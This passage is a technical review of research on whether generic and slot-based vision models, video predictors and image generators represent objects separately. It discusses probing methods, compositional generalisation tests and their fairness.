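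Under both methods, a probe can get answers right without using the image. Suppose each scene has two objects, each red or blue with equal probability. A shared slot probe that always predicts "red" is right half the time. A scene-vector probe that always predicts "one red, one blue" is right 75% of the time. Loss matching counts both of its predictions as correct in the half of scenes with one object of each colour, and one as correct in the other half, where the objects have the same colour.

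The advantage shrinks when the same matching is used for several attributes. If each object is also a square or a circle with equal probability, the constant guess "red square, blue circle" gets 69% of the attributes right, because the pairing that gets the most colours right may not get the most shapes right. With deterministic matching, the advantage is mostly limited to the attribute that comes first in the sorting rule.

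Position scores also benefit. If two objects have horizontal positions drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the constant guesses 1/3 and 2/3 reach an *R*² of 1/3, whereas a single constant guess for every object scores 0. A VAE could therefore appear to encode position even if its scene vector contributed nothing. Dittadi and colleagues used trained constant guesses as a baseline, which shows how much of each score can be reached without the image.

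### What the probes recovered

With loss matching, probes on slots predicted most attributes accurately in most datasets. Probes on VAEs tended to score lower, sometimes only slightly, and their results varied by attribute.

| Dataset | Attribute | Result from the scene vector |
|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | Colour, size | Clearly above the constant guess even with a linear probe, but below the slot models; larger probes don't help |
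| CLEVR | Position | High score, but the constant guess also scores high |
| Multi-dSprites | Scale, position | High score, but the constant guess also scores high |
| Shapestacks | Colour | No better than the constant guess with a linear probe; fairly high accuracy with one or two hidden layers |
| Tetrominoes | Colour | Clearly above the constant guess |
| Tetrominoes | Shape | No better than the constant guess with a linear probe; fairly high accuracy with one or two hidden layers |
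| Tetrominoes | Position | High score, but the constant guess also scores high |

The VAEs encoded the shapes in Tetrominoes, but a linear probe could not extract them. A linear probe on Slot Attention scored perfectly. Slots do not always encode attributes linearly, however. In CLEVR, adding a hidden layer to the probe also greatly improved predictions of colour from Slot Attention, and of shape from both Slot Attention and MONet.

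For many other attributes, even three hidden layers did not noticeably improve the VAE scores. Dittadi and colleagues take this as a sign that the information is often hard to access. Some of it may also be missing, since a VAE compresses the image and can lose detail. They found that models with larger reconstruction errors also tended to give worse attribute predictions.

High accuracy on one attribute also does not show binding, meaning that the vector links the attributes of each object together. Suppose a scene vector recorded only which colours are present. The probe could list them, the algorithm could pair each with an object of that colour, and colour accuracy would be perfect even though the vector did not link any colour to a shape or place. The CLEVR result for colour is compatible with such a code. A probe would have to predict several attributes of the same object correctly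 together to rule it out.

Slot models that divided the scene more accurately also gave better attribute predictions, and this correlation was generally stronger than the one between reconstruction error and attribute prediction. Dittadi and colleagues conclude that having a notion of objects matters more for this task than accurate reconstruction. But the test may produce part of the correlation, because a shared probe makes one prediction per slot. If a slot contains two objects, that prediction can be correct for at most one of them.

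### Unfamiliar objects and crowded scenes

To test whether an unfamiliar object affects how a model encodes the other objects in a scene, Dittadi and colleagues repainted one object in the style of Hokusai's print *The Great Wave off Kanagawa*, shifted its colour, or added a triangle to Multi-dSprites, which has none. In slot models, the altered object's attributes became harder to predict, but the other objects were largely unaffected. Retraining the probe on altered scenes did not help much, so the problem lay at least partly in the altered object's representation. This experiment is the most direct test of whether a scene vector keeps objects apart, but it was inconclusive for the VAEs. They showed a similar pattern to the slot models, but their scores were often too close to those of a constant guess.

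Changes to the whole scene generally made attribute predictions worse for both kinds of model. These changes were covering part of the image with a grey square, enlarging its centre, and adding more objects than the training images contained. Retraining the probes recovered only a little of the lost performance.

After training on CLEVR scenes of up to six objects, the VAEs could reconstruct scenes with more than six and usually produced the right number, although some objects had the wrong size, colour or shape. Dittadi and colleagues call this surprising, because nothing in a VAE's design favours it. A code with six fixed places, one per object, would have no room for a seventh, so the VAEs must have learned something more flexible. The wrong attributes limit the result, as does the reconstruction error, which rose more for the VAEs than for the slot models. A wrong colour might belong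 to another object in the scene, which would be a binding error, or the decoder might have decoded an unfamiliar code incorrectly.

### Whether the comparison is fair

In the doctoral thesis *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations*, Dittadi (2022), the study's first author, also questions its comparison of slots with scene vectors, calling it "arguably still not entirely fair". The task is to predict a set of objects, and a slot model already provides a set of vectors. The probe on a scene vector is larger, cannot reuse its weights from one object to the next, and may have to learn to sort. When a test scene has extra objects, this probe has to extrapolate, whereas the slot probe runs on more slots.

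A VAE's decoder also has to draw the whole image at once, while a typical slot decoder draws one object and is reused for each slot. Dittadi used fairly large VAEs to get acceptable reconstructions, but noted that the largest slot models had a comparable number of parameters. Some of the bias in the comparison favours the VAEs, since their constant guesses score higher.

The gap in scores is weak evidence for the built-in view. A shared probe gets one training example for every object in an image, while the probe on a scene vector gets only one per image. The scene-vector probe is also larger, and might score as well if it were trained on more than 10,000 labelled images. The models also differ in their decoders and, in some cases, their training objectives, so the study does not isolate the effect of slots. The baseline is a constant guess rather than an untrained encoder, so it does not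 show what training contributed.

Someone who holds the built-in view could reply that the supposed unfairness is the advantage of slots, since a shared probe benefits from the common format that Greff and colleagues ask for. This is a good argument that slots make object attributes easier to use, but it does not show that a generic autoencoder fails to separate objects. The autoencoder's code could keep objects in separate directions of the scene vector without listing them individually for the probe.

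Dittadi considers it an open question whether simpler models would be enough given sufficient data and scale. VAEs are easier to train, whereas slot models are sensitive to their settings and random starts, and can become much less useful when they divide a scene badly. The thesis proposes comparing the models on other tasks, such as answering questions about relations between objects.

*COAT Measuring Object Compositionality in Emergent Representations* avoids matching altogether by testing representations with arithmetic. Suppose image B differs from image A by a change to one object, and D differs from C by the same change. If the representation handles objects separately, the vector for B minus the vector for A, plus the vector for C, should be close to the vector for D. Raw pixels also pass this test when the objects barely overlap, so it needs scenes in which objects hide one another.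 Even then, passing would not show that the representation binds attributes to objects, because the additive code behind the superposition catastrophe satisfies the equation exactly.

A generic architecture may also do better with a different training objective. *Towards Object-Centric Learning with General Purpose Architectures* adds two penalties to a general-purpose transformer autoencoder, one on its attention weights, and reports competitive object representations. This weakens the case for a special architecture, but the penalties were still chosen to separate objects.

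### Unfamiliar combinations of attributes

The built-in view also predicts that generic models will fail on new combinations of familiar features. The psychologist Milton Montero and colleagues tested this using images with a single main object. Such images can show whether a model reuses what it has learned about shape when the colour or position changes, though not whether it keeps several objects apart.

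Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, trained VAEs on two collections. The dSprites images show one white shape on black, and the 3D Shapes images show one solid in a room with coloured floor and walls. The researchers removed some images from training and asked the models to redraw them later, at three levels of difficulty:

- In recombination-to-element, the model misses one narrow combination of all the attributes, such as small ellipses at certain angles in one corner.
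- In recombination-to-range, it misses every image with a certain pair of attributes, such as all squares in the right half. It still sees squares on the left and other shapes on the right.
- In extrapolation, it misses a whole range of one attribute, such as every shape in the right half.

All the models passed the first test and failed the other two. When a square was on the right, models with mixed codes tended to draw a blob in the correct place. Models with more disentangled codes drew the most similar shape they had seen there. Montero and colleagues also gave a decoder the true attributes in place of a learned code, and it still could not draw the missing combinations. They conclude that the models relied on similarity to training images. Having a separate number for each attribute was therefore not enough for a model to combine attributes in new ways.

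Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Lost in Latent Space*, found that the encoder was also at fault. Many of the codes it produced for unfamiliar images were shifted towards codes for familiar combinations, so the error arose before decoding. The same happened when they trained encoders to predict the true attribute values directly, without reconstructing the image.

But the models could redraw unfamiliar pairings of attributes that controlled different pixels, such as floor colour and wall colour, or object shape and background colour. Montero and colleagues explain that a model can learn such attributes separately, whereas shape and position together determine what each pixel shows. Attributes of different objects also mostly control different pixels, so a generic autoencoder may reconstruct new combinations of objects more easily than new combinations of one object's attributes.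 The analogy is imperfect because objects move and overlap, while floors and walls stay in place.

Montero, Bowers and Malhotra (2024), in *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation*, then compared slot-based models with a Wasserstein autoencoder, a generic model similar to a VAE. Their first two tests used Slot Attention, and the third used FgSeg, a simplified model they built with a single slot that represents the foreground and ignores the background. They also made new images from the twelve pentominoes, shapes of five joined squares. Pentominoes consist of straight lines and right angles that recur from shape to shape, whereas a heart at a new angle contains curves the model has never drawn at that angle. The errors below are sums of squared pixel differences, and the ratios are calculated from them.

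| Unfamiliar combination | Model | Error on familiar images | Error on unfamiliar images | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pill shape in half of the colours | Slot Attention | 1.63 | 9.76 | 6.0 |
| | Wasserstein autoencoder | 18.66 | 180.34 | 9.7 |
| Heart at half of the angles | Slot Attention | 1.50 | 3.06 | 2.0 |
| | Wasserstein autoencoder | 7.10 | 14.20 | 2.0 |
| Four pentominoes at half of the angles | FgSeg | 1.11 | 2.15 | 1.9 |
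| | Wasserstein autoencoder | 5.30 | 10.55 | 2.0 |

In the first test, an error below about 20 is usually invisible, so Slot Attention reconstructed the pills well and the generic model failed. The sample images of pentominoes also favour FgSeg, which reconstructed three shapes absent from its training. But the generic model was several times worse even on familiar images, and for hearts and pentominoes both models' errors roughly doubled. Some of the generic model's disadvantage may therefore reflect poorer reconstruction in general, and a stronger generic autoencoder would make a better comparison. Montero and colleagues used only one random start per test, after preliminary runs showed no significant differences between starts.

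FgSeg has only one slot, so competition between slots cannot explain its success. Montero and colleagues credit a decoder that draws each object separately and the position information that Slot Attention attaches to image patches. FgSeg keeps a simplified form of that decoder, which determines for each pixel whether the slot should draw it. The advantage may come more from separating an object from its background than from dividing a scene among several slots.

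Attributes could be hard to read from the code even when the decoder drew the image well. A linear probe could not identify the pentominoes from FgSeg's code, and more powerful probes did much worse on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. Their shape accuracy fell from 97.7% to 49.9% for FgSeg and from 49.0% to 25.8% for the generic autoencoder. FgSeg's decoder could draw a familiar shape at a new angle from its code, but a probe trained on other angles often could not identify the shape.

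## Whether learning to predict the next frame separates objects

An autoencoder learns from single images, so only appearance indicates that a ball's pixels belong together. In a video, those pixels also move together, and a model that predicts the next frame might do better by encoding them as a unit. Saanum, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues tested this in *Next State Prediction Gives Rise to Entangled, Yet Compositional Representations of Objects* (2024) by training similar networks with and without prediction and comparing them with slot models.

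### Four training objectives and their slot counterparts

Each generic model has a convolutional encoder *e* that turns a frame *x*<sub>*t*</sub> into a scene vector *z*<sub>*t*</sub> of 50 numbers, or 500 for the MOVi videos. The autoencoders also have a decoder *g* that draws an image from a scene vector. The models that predict have a dynamics module, which takes *z*<sub>*t*</sub>, along with the action applied to the objects if there is one, and outputs *ẑ*<sub>*t*+1</sub>, its prediction of the next scene vector. The four models minimise different losses:

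- The static autoencoder redraws the current frame: ‖*x*<sub>*t*</sub> − *g*(*z*<sub>*t*</sub>)‖².
- The sequential autoencoder draws the next frame from the predicted vector, which must also match the true one: ‖*x*<sub>*t*+1</sub> − *g*(*ẑ*<sub>*t*+1</sub>)‖² + ‖*z*<sub>*t*+1</sub> − *ẑ*<sub>*t*+1</sub>‖².
- The static contrastive model matches a frame with an altered copy of itself, *h*(*x*<sub>*t*</sub>): ‖*z*<sub>*t*</sub> − *e*(*h*(*x*<sub>*t*</sub>))‖² + max(0, λ − ‖*z*<sub>*t*</sub> − *e*(*h*(*x*<sup>−</sup>))‖²).
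- The contrastive predictor matches its prediction with the next frame: ‖*z*<sub>*t*+1</sub> − *ẑ*<sub>*t*+1</sub>‖² + max(0, λ − ‖*z*<sup>−</sup> − *ẑ*<sub>*t*+1</sub>‖²).

Here *x*<sup>−</sup> is another frame and *z*<sup>−</sup> is its scene vector. The last term in each contrastive loss pushes the vectors of different frames apart until their squared distance reaches λ. Without this term, the encoder could bring the loss to zero by giving every frame the same vector. None of the four losses refers to objects.

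Slot Attention is the slot-based counterpart of the autoencoders. The contrastive structured world model is the slot-based counterpart of the contrastive predictor. It uses the same loss but divides its code into slots and computes how the slots affect one another.

Saanum and colleagues used five datasets. In the first, actions push cubes across a grid. The second, three-body physics, shows three interacting bodies. The third is a new version of Multi-dSprites, in which four sprites with different shapes and colours change position, size and orientation at random. MOVi (simple) has 14,000 videos of the same five cubes colliding. MOVi-A has almost 10,000 videos, and the number of objects, their shapes and their physical properties vary between videos.

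### Object separability

To measure how well a scene vector keeps objects apart, Saanum and colleagues made pairs of frames that differ in only one object. They encoded both frames, took the absolute difference between the two vectors at each position, and trained a linear classifier to predict which object had changed from these differences. Object separability is the classifier's accuracy on new pairs. A penalty on the size of the classifier's weights encourages it to rely on few positions.

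A model can score high even if every number in its scene vector depends on more than one object. Suppose the vector has two numbers, *z*<sub>1</sub> = *p* + 3*q* and *z*<sub>2</sub> = 3*p* + *q*, where *p* is the position of a square and *q* that of a circle. If the square moves by *a*, the absolute differences are (|*a*|, 3|*a*|). If the circle moves by *a*, they are (3|*a*|, |*a*|). Subtracting the first difference from the second gives 2|*a*| for the square and −2|*a*| for the circle, so a linear classifier can separate the two objects perfectly.

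A representation can score low even when it contains the information about the objects. For example, a linear probe can read both shapes' positions exactly from the rotated code (*p* + *q*)/√2 and (*p* − *q*)/√2, used earlier to show why data alone cannot guarantee disentanglement. But moving either shape by *a* changes both numbers by |*a*|/√2, so the classifier has to guess. An exact tie is less likely with 50 or 500 numbers, but the score still depends on how the code aligns with the individual numbers in the vector.

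### What prediction changed

With the most training data, the contrastive predictor scored close to 100% on cubes and three-body physics, and about 70% on Multi-dSprites and the two MOVi datasets. If every object changes equally often, guessing scores 33% on three-body physics, 25% on Multi-dSprites and 20% on MOVi (simple). Untrained networks scored only slightly above chance, so training produced most of the separation. Scores rose as the training sets grew.

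The static contrastive model scored close to chance on frames from the same kind of video. The difference is large, but prediction may not explain all of it. The static model learns to give a frame and its altered copy the same vector. If the alterations shift or crop the image, the encoder learns to ignore small changes in position, which are among the changes the test uses.

The two autoencoders avoid this problem because neither has to ignore alterations. The sequential autoencoder separated objects much better than the static one. Its separation score rose steadily with more data on four of the five datasets, while the static autoencoder's did so only on Multi-dSprites. With enough data, both reconstructed scenes nearly as well as Slot Attention, but the static autoencoder reconstructed unfamiliar MOVi scenes better than the sequential one. A model can therefore reconstruct a scene accurately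 without a representation in which the objects are easy to separate.

These results favour the training-objective view, because the encoder and data stayed the same while the objective changed. They also partly fit the convergence view, because separation improved with more data. In most of the autoencoder comparisons, however, more data helped reliably only when the model was trained to predict the next frame.

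### Comparison with the slot model

Saanum and colleagues also measured how well the contrastive models predict. They ran each model forward for ten steps, or three on the MOVi datasets, without showing it the intermediate frames. They counted a prediction as correct if the true final frame had the closest scene vector among 1,000 candidates. The generic predictor matched the slot model on all five datasets and often beat it.

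Slots are therefore unnecessary for this kind of prediction, but the measure is lenient because it scores each model against its own scene vectors. An encoder that ignored one of five cubes could still pick out the right frame most of the time, because the positions of the other four would distinguish that frame from nearly all the candidates.

The two models also came to represent scenes in similar ways. For each model, Saanum and colleagues computed the distance between every pair of scene vectors, then correlated the two sets of distances. The correlation rose with training data to about 0.8 on average across cubes, three-body physics and Multi-dSprites. It was much lower for the autoencoder and did not rise in the same way. More data therefore brought the representations together only under a suitable objective, which qualifies the Platonic representation hypothesis. The correlation is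 weak evidence that the two similar models divide scenes into objects in the same way, because it compares whole scenes and both models had the same loss.

Saanum and colleagues also tested whether the contrastive predictor's scene vectors could be converted into slots. They froze the encoder after training it on cubes, then trained a slot decoder on the vectors. The decoder learned to draw the cubes separately and combine them into an accurate image. The vectors therefore contained enough information to recover each cube, although the decoder's architecture encouraged it to separate them.

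### Shared codes for actions

In the generic predictor, the same action on different objects produced similar changes in the scene vector. For example, pushing the red cube along one axis of the grid changed the vector in much the same way as pushing the blue cube along it. Saanum and colleagues took 300 pairs of frames from cubes and Multi-dSprites and compared the absolute changes using cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The changes clustered by object in both kinds of model, more clearly with slots. They also clustered by action, more clearly in the generic model.

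Saanum and colleagues suggest that this overlap lets a model apply what it has learned about one object to another. The overlap also weakens Greff and colleagues' objection that a plain network's codes for different objects would have nothing in common. But the comparison is unfair to slot models. If each object occupies its own slot, changes to two objects affect different parts of the full code, so their cosine similarity is zero even if both slots change in the same way. Comparing the changes slot by slot would better test whether slot models share codes for actions.

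### What the score leaves untested

Separability rules out a scene vector that lists the colours present and the occupied positions without linking them. With such a vector, moving the red cube would change only the list of positions, so the classifier could not identify which cube had moved. A high score on cubes therefore requires the representation to link an object's identity to its position in some way.

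That connection may hold only for familiar objects. In MOVi (simple), the same five cubes appear in every video, so a network could learn a separate set of numbers for each cube. It would score perfectly but might have no way to represent a new cube, or one that had swapped colours with another. The classifier's labels must also mean the same thing in every scene. This is easy when the same objects always appear, but when they vary, as in MOVi-A, the experimenter has to decide which object in one video corresponds to which in the next.

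The score doesn't show whether a probe could read an object's colour, shape or size, or whether the model could tell apart two identical objects. It also allows the change caused by moving an object to depend on the rest of the scene, as long as the classifier can still recognise it. *COAT Measuring Object Compositionality in Emergent Representations* uses vector arithmetic to test for this dependence. On CLEVR, generative models designed for disentanglement were less compositional than one might expect.

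### A contrary result from physics tests

*Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology* (Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues, 2022) found that models without separate object codes learned much less about physics. Its method comes from research on infants, who tend to look longer at physically impossible events. A model's equivalent of surprise is its prediction error, summed over a video.

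Each test has two possible videos and two impossible ones, made by splicing together frames of the possible ones. Together, the impossible videos contain the same frames and the same pairs of neighbouring frames as the possible ones, so a model can succeed only by using longer stretches of the video. It passes a test if its total error is larger for the impossible videos, and guessing would pass half the tests.

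The object-based model is PLATO, short for Physics Learning through Auto-encoding and Tracking Objects. It receives the true mask of every object, up to eight, and encodes each object as a code of 16 numbers. The masks keep the same order throughout a video, which identifies each object from frame to frame. A second network predicts each object's next code, taking into account its interactions with the others.

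For comparison, Piloto and colleagues built two flat models, which encode the whole frame as one vector. The smaller model's vector has 16 numbers, and its predictor has as many trainable parameters as PLATO's. The larger model's vector has 128 numbers, the same total as PLATO's eight codes, and its predictor has about four million more parameters than PLATO's. The larger model did better than the smaller one but worse than PLATO. The table gives the average over five training runs, with 5,000 tests per concept.

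| Concept | Example of an impossible event | PLATO | Larger flat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity | A ball passes behind two pillars without appearing in the gap | 89.1% | 71% |
| Directional inertia | A ball rebounds from a block in the wrong direction | 72.7% | 69% |
| Object persistence | A plank falls flat over an object, as if the object had vanished | 67.8% | 51% |
| Solidity | A block drops through a container and the floor | 71.9% | 50% |
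| Unchangeableness | Objects swap places behind a curtain | 65.6% | 49.3% |

The flat model's results on the first two concepts varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 15 and 20 percentage points, so at least one flat model must have scored above PLATO's average on directional inertia. Directional inertia is the only concept whose tests never hide the object. Tests of the other four concepts depend on memory as well as on separating objects.

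These results conflict less with Saanum and colleagues' than they seem to, because the two studies trained their encoders differently. Piloto and colleagues first trained each encoder to reconstruct single images, then froze it and trained only the predictor. The flat model's scene vector therefore came from static reconstruction, the objective that separated objects poorly in Saanum and colleagues' later study, and learning to predict could not change how the model encoded scenes. Saanum and colleagues trained the encoder and dynamics module of their predictive models together.

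PLATO also had information from the masks and tracking that the flat models lacked. Piloto and colleagues point out that this information was not enough by itself, since PLATO failed the tests when its predictor was untrained. This shows that PLATO needed to learn physics, but it does not show that a flat model with equivalent information would still have done as badly.

The tests also differ in difficulty. Saanum and colleagues tested new arrangements from the same datasets. Piloto and colleagues tested events that never occurred in training, and in their preliminary work the gap between flat and object-based models was considerably smaller when the training videos resembled the tests. Explicit object representations may therefore help most with unfamiliar events. Researchers could test whether they are necessary by training a flat encoder jointly with its predictor and running it on the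 same physics tests.

### Finding objects by moving one patch

Another way to look for objects in a video predictor is to change its input and examine its output, without training a probe. *Unifying (Machine) Vision via Counterfactual World Modeling* (Bear, Feigelis and colleagues, 2023) does this with an ordinary vision transformer. During training, the model receives a complete frame and about 1% of the patches of a slightly later one, and predicts the rest. The first frame shows what things look like, and the visible patches of the later one show how they have moved.

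To find an object in a still image, Bear and colleagues copy one of the image's patches to a nearby position in an otherwise empty second frame. The transformer fills in the rest of this frame, and an algorithm estimates how far each pixel has moved. If the patch comes from a horse and the whole horse moves with it, the moving pixels outline the horse. Bear and colleagues call the horse a Spelke object, after the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, because it is a collection of matter that moves together in everyday physical interactions.

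Unlike a supervised probe, the method does not train a classifier to find objects from human labels. The grouping also affects the model's own predictions, so it is not just information that a separate network could extract. The researcher still has to interpret the result. A moving patch could mean that the camera moved, so one version of the model also takes camera motion as input, which the researcher sets to zero. When one object rests on another, moving the lower one may move both. Bear and colleagues then mark more patches as stationary to isolate the object they want, so some of the separation comes from the person choosing the patches.

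Bear and colleagues present examples of the segments without scoring them. In *Discovering and using Spelke segments*, Venkatesh, Kotar and colleagues (2025) later compared the method with others on 500 images where only movable things were outlined. The score is the area shared by the predicted and true outlines, divided by the total area they cover. Given a point on each object, counterfactual world modelling averaged 0.48, about the same as the attention maps of DINO models (0.46 to 0.50). It often merged neighbouring objects because it produces a single prediction. If a person's hand could move alone or with the whole body, the prediction is a blurred average of the two outcomes.

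Venkatesh and colleagues' own model, SpelkeNet, predicts a range of possible motions. It is a transformer with seven billion parameters and the standard architecture of a language model, trained largely on internet videos. Its input is an image and a "virtual poke", a small motion at one point, with the camera held still. It generates the motion of the rest of the scene, one small region at a time. The researchers poke the same point in eight directions, generate three samples for each, and group the pixels that tend to move in the direction of the poke.

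When given points, SpelkeNet scored 0.68, compared with 0.62 for SAM2, a leading segmentation model trained on labelled masks. The benchmark suits SpelkeNet, because SAM2 also outlines parts and printed designs that do not move separately. When the models had to find all the objects without points, SpelkeNet's score fell to 0.57, while SAM2 scored 0.68. But SAM2 also proposed many segments that matched no object, and on a measure that penalises these, SpelkeNet scored 0.38 and SAM2 scored 0.17.

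SpelkeNet's results are good evidence that a large generic predictor can group the parts of many objects in real photographs. It is less clear what the training objective contributed, because Venkatesh and colleagues did not compare SpelkeNet with the same network trained on another task. SpelkeNet also learned from maps of pixel motion computed by another model, in which a moving object already stands out from its background. Things that move together are also not always one object, so a poke to the bottom object in a stack also selects everything it supports.

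### World models for robots

Researchers building robot world models, which predict the results of possible actions, have recently compared generic and slot models directly. *GOLeWM* (Donninelli and Panizon, 2026) trains a slot model whose encoder learns from prediction instead of reconstruction. The model has two predictors, one for the slots and one for a scene vector computed from them. A contrastive loss encourages each slot to cover similar content across frames.

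Donninelli and Panizon compared GOLeWM with published results for other models on PushT, a simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block towards a goal. LeWM learns a single scene vector and its dynamics together from pixels. DINO-WM learns to predict the patch tokens of a frozen DINOv2 model. The probe columns below give the correlation between a linear probe's predictions and the true values, where 1 is perfect. The last column shows how often the robot reached its goal.

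| Representation | Pusher position | Block position | Block angle | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM, scene vector | 0.974 | 0.986 | 0.902 | 84.7% |
| DINO-WM, patch tokens | 0.977 | 0.997 | 0.979 | 74.0% |
| GOLeWM, scene vector | 0.983 | 0.992 | 0.850 | 88.1% |
| GOLeWM, all slots together | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.939 | 96.1% |

The positions were easy to read from all four representations, with or without slots. The differences were larger for the block's angle, which was easiest to read from DINO-WM's generic tokens. Based on the squared correlations, the probes explained about 96% of the variation in angle for DINO-WM, 88% for GOLeWM's slots and 81% for LeWM. DINO-WM had the advantage of pretraining on a large collection of images, whereas the other models in the table learned from the task's own videos. It nevertheless reached the fewest goals, so easily readable information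 about objects does not guarantee good planning.

Slots alone do not explain GOLeWM's success. Donninelli and Panizon also trained a version whose encoder learned by reconstructing images instead of predicting a scene vector. It reached 81.0% of its goals, fewer than LeWM, which has no slots. When they instead removed only the predictor for the scene vector, success fell from 98.3% to 56.0%, although they trained each version only once. As in Saanum and colleagues' experiments, prediction mattered to how useful the representation was.

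Some slots also contained information about objects other than the one they covered. A linear probe could predict the block's position from the slot that covered the pusher, with a correlation of 0.873. Some of this may reflect the task itself, since a robot that pushes a block is usually near it. This explanation is harder to apply to a slot that covered mainly the background. That slot accounted for less than 0.01% of the variation in the slots, but a small neural network could predict the block's angle from it with a correlation of 0.897, the same as from the entire scene vector. With a linear probe, the correlation was only 0.397. In this model, information about each object was easiest to read from one slot but was also present in others.

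PushT has only one pusher and one block, so these probes cannot show whether a model would keep objects separate in a crowded scene. In *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test by changing how the objects in PushT looked after training. LeWM's success collapsed, while DINO-WM's fell only moderately. A slot model built on pretrained features similar to DINO-WM's did best. Predicting the next state had given LeWM an accurate code for the pusher and block it was trained on, but that code did not carry over well to objects that looked different.

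## Objects inside image and video generators

A generator could produce a convincing picture of a dog on a lawn whether it represents the dog as a unit or has only learned which colours and textures usually appear side by side. To tell which is the case, researchers read the network's activity during generation, alter that activity, or ask for combinations of objects that were missing from the training data.

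### One object against its background

In an early study, *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) probed the image generator Stable Diffusion. Its diffusion network denoises a latent, a small grid of numbers that a VAE can expand into a full image. The experiment used 15 denoising steps.

Chen and colleagues generated 1,000 images and kept 617 after discarding those that were offensive, corrupted, or lacked depth or a clear object. Generated images have no true labels, so a separate model outlined the salient object in each, the one that stands out most to a viewer. Linear probes trained on 246 images predicted this outline from the network's activity for the other 371. The predictions were measured by Dice score, which is twice the area that two outlines share, divided by the sum of their areas, so 1 is a perfect match. The probes averaged 0.85 at the last step of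 generation. The best score for probes on a network with random weights was 0.30.

Most of the rise came in the first five steps, and the score reached 0.84 by step 5. At the earliest steps, a person can make out almost nothing in the decoded image, and the model that supplied the outlines could not find the object either. A probe on the VAE's activity scored 0.15 at step 5 and 0.71 at step 15.

To test whether the image depends on this activity, Chen and colleagues shifted each outline by 90 to 120 pixels in both directions, in images 512 pixels wide. During the first five steps, they adjusted the activity of several layers until the frozen probe predicted the shifted outline. They kept the prompt and the starting noise the same. Over 1,855 trials, the median Dice score between the shifted outline and the object in the new image was 0.69, compared with 0.46 if the object had stayed where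 it was. The network therefore uses the activity that the probe reads, although the objects did not always match the shifted outlines exactly.

These results don't show that the network distinguishes one object from another. The probe labels each location as object or background, so a red square and a blue circle in the foreground would get the same label, and their outlines would merge where they touch. A network with a single feature for "foreground" could pass both the probing and intervention tests. Chen and colleagues also found a linear code for depth, which can separate objects at different distances but not adjacent objects at the same distance. They added a second object to a few pictures by editing that code, but they had to prepare each case by hand and did not score the results.

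### Plain and structured generators

In *Investigating Object Compositionality in Generative Adversarial Networks*, van Steenkiste, Kurach and colleagues (2018) trained generative adversarial networks (GANs) on scenes of several objects. A GAN trains a generator against a second network, which learns to tell generated pictures from real ones. A plain generator draws the whole picture from one random vector, while the structured generator in this study uses several, much like slots. One network draws an object from each vector with the same weights, and the generator layers the drawings into a single picture. One optional part lets the vectors influence one another, and another draws a background. The training images came from CLEVR or showed three handwritten digits, on a plain background or over a photograph.

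When the researchers changed one vector of the structured generator, usually only one digit changed, whereas changing the plain generator's vector changed the whole scene. They conclude that the plain vector entangles the objects, but the test is biased against it because the change was in a random direction. Even if a plain vector had a separate set of directions for each digit, a random step would move it a little along all of them and so change every digit. A fairer test would search the plain generator for directions that change only one digit.

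A clearer advantage of the structured generator is that its separate drawings double as object masks. Van Steenkiste and colleagues trained a segmentation network on generated pictures and their masks, then tested it on images from the original dataset. For independently chosen digits, it scored 0.886 for agreement with the true masks, compared with 0.890 for the same network trained on true masks. For digits over photographs, the scores were 0.814 and 0.950. Human raters also preferred the structured generator's pictures and more often counted the right number of digits in them. But its vectors did not always correspond to single objects, since on CLEVR scenes with more objects than vectors, the generator could draw a group of up to three objects from one vector.

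*Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) trains generators with no object-centric structure to draw two objects, each with a given colour and shape, in one of eight spatial relations named in the prompt. When each word of the prompt had a random vector, the network developed one attention head that read the relation and another that read the individual objects. With the pretrained text encoder T5, whose word vectors already mix information from across the prompt, the network read everything from a single token. Interventions on the network supported both accounts. Since the task was the same in both cases, the way a generator handles separate objects can depend on how their descriptions are encoded, which is some evidence against a strong version of the convergence view.

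### New combinations of moving objects

If a video generator represents objects separately, it should handle new combinations of familiar objects. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested this in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*. They trained diffusion transformers from scratch on simulated 2D videos, so they knew exactly which combinations the networks had seen. Only the VAE that compressed the videos was pretrained. Each network received the opening of a video and generated the rest.

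In the main test, objects fell and collided in scenes that each contained a red ball and four of eight other kinds of object, such as bars, jars and fixed black balls. Kang and colleagues used up to 60 of the 70 possible combinations for training, with 100,000 videos of each, and held back ten. People then judged which of the generated videos broke the laws of physics.

| Parameters | Combinations in training | Abnormal videos, familiar combinations | Abnormal videos, new combinations |
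|---|---|---|---|
| 456 million | 6 | 3% | 67% |
| 456 million | 30 | 3% | 18% |
| 456 million | 60 | 2% | 10% |
| 90 million | 60 | 3% | 24% |

The six combinations in the smallest training set included every pair of the eight kinds of object. A network that had learned each object and each pairwise interaction separately could have worked out most of the new scenes, but two thirds of the videos the actual network generated were abnormal. Errors became much rarer when the training set included more combinations. Kang and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety, but the number of training videos also rose tenfold. The larger network did better than the smaller one, as the convergence view predicts.

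A smaller experiment gives more direct evidence that the network handles objects separately. In half of the training videos, a blue square moved while a red ball stood still. In the other half, the ball bounced off a wall while the square stood still. The network correctly generated both motions in a scene where both objects moved, although no training video had shown this. However, the ball was always red and the square always blue, so the network could have learned a dedicated code for each, a kind of solution that Greff and colleagues consider inadequate.

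Kang and colleagues then tested which attributes of an object the network keeps when two of them conflict. In one experiment, every training video showed either a red ball or a blue square moving at constant speed. These videos fit both the rule that objects keep their shape and the rule that blue objects are square. The test videos began with three frames of a blue ball or a red square. In all 1,400 cases, the object immediately changed shape to match its colour, so the blue ball became a blue square. In similar tests of the other pairs, the network kept whichever attribute came earlier in the order colour, size, velocity, shape and changed the other. For example, it changed the size in all 202 tests of colour against size.

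Each scene had only one object, so these errors are not mix-ups in which two objects exchange attributes. They show that the network did not carry shape forward from frame to frame independently of colour. In the training data, however, each colour came with only one shape, so the result shows which regularity the network relied on when both fit the training data. A network trained on all the pairings might behave differently.

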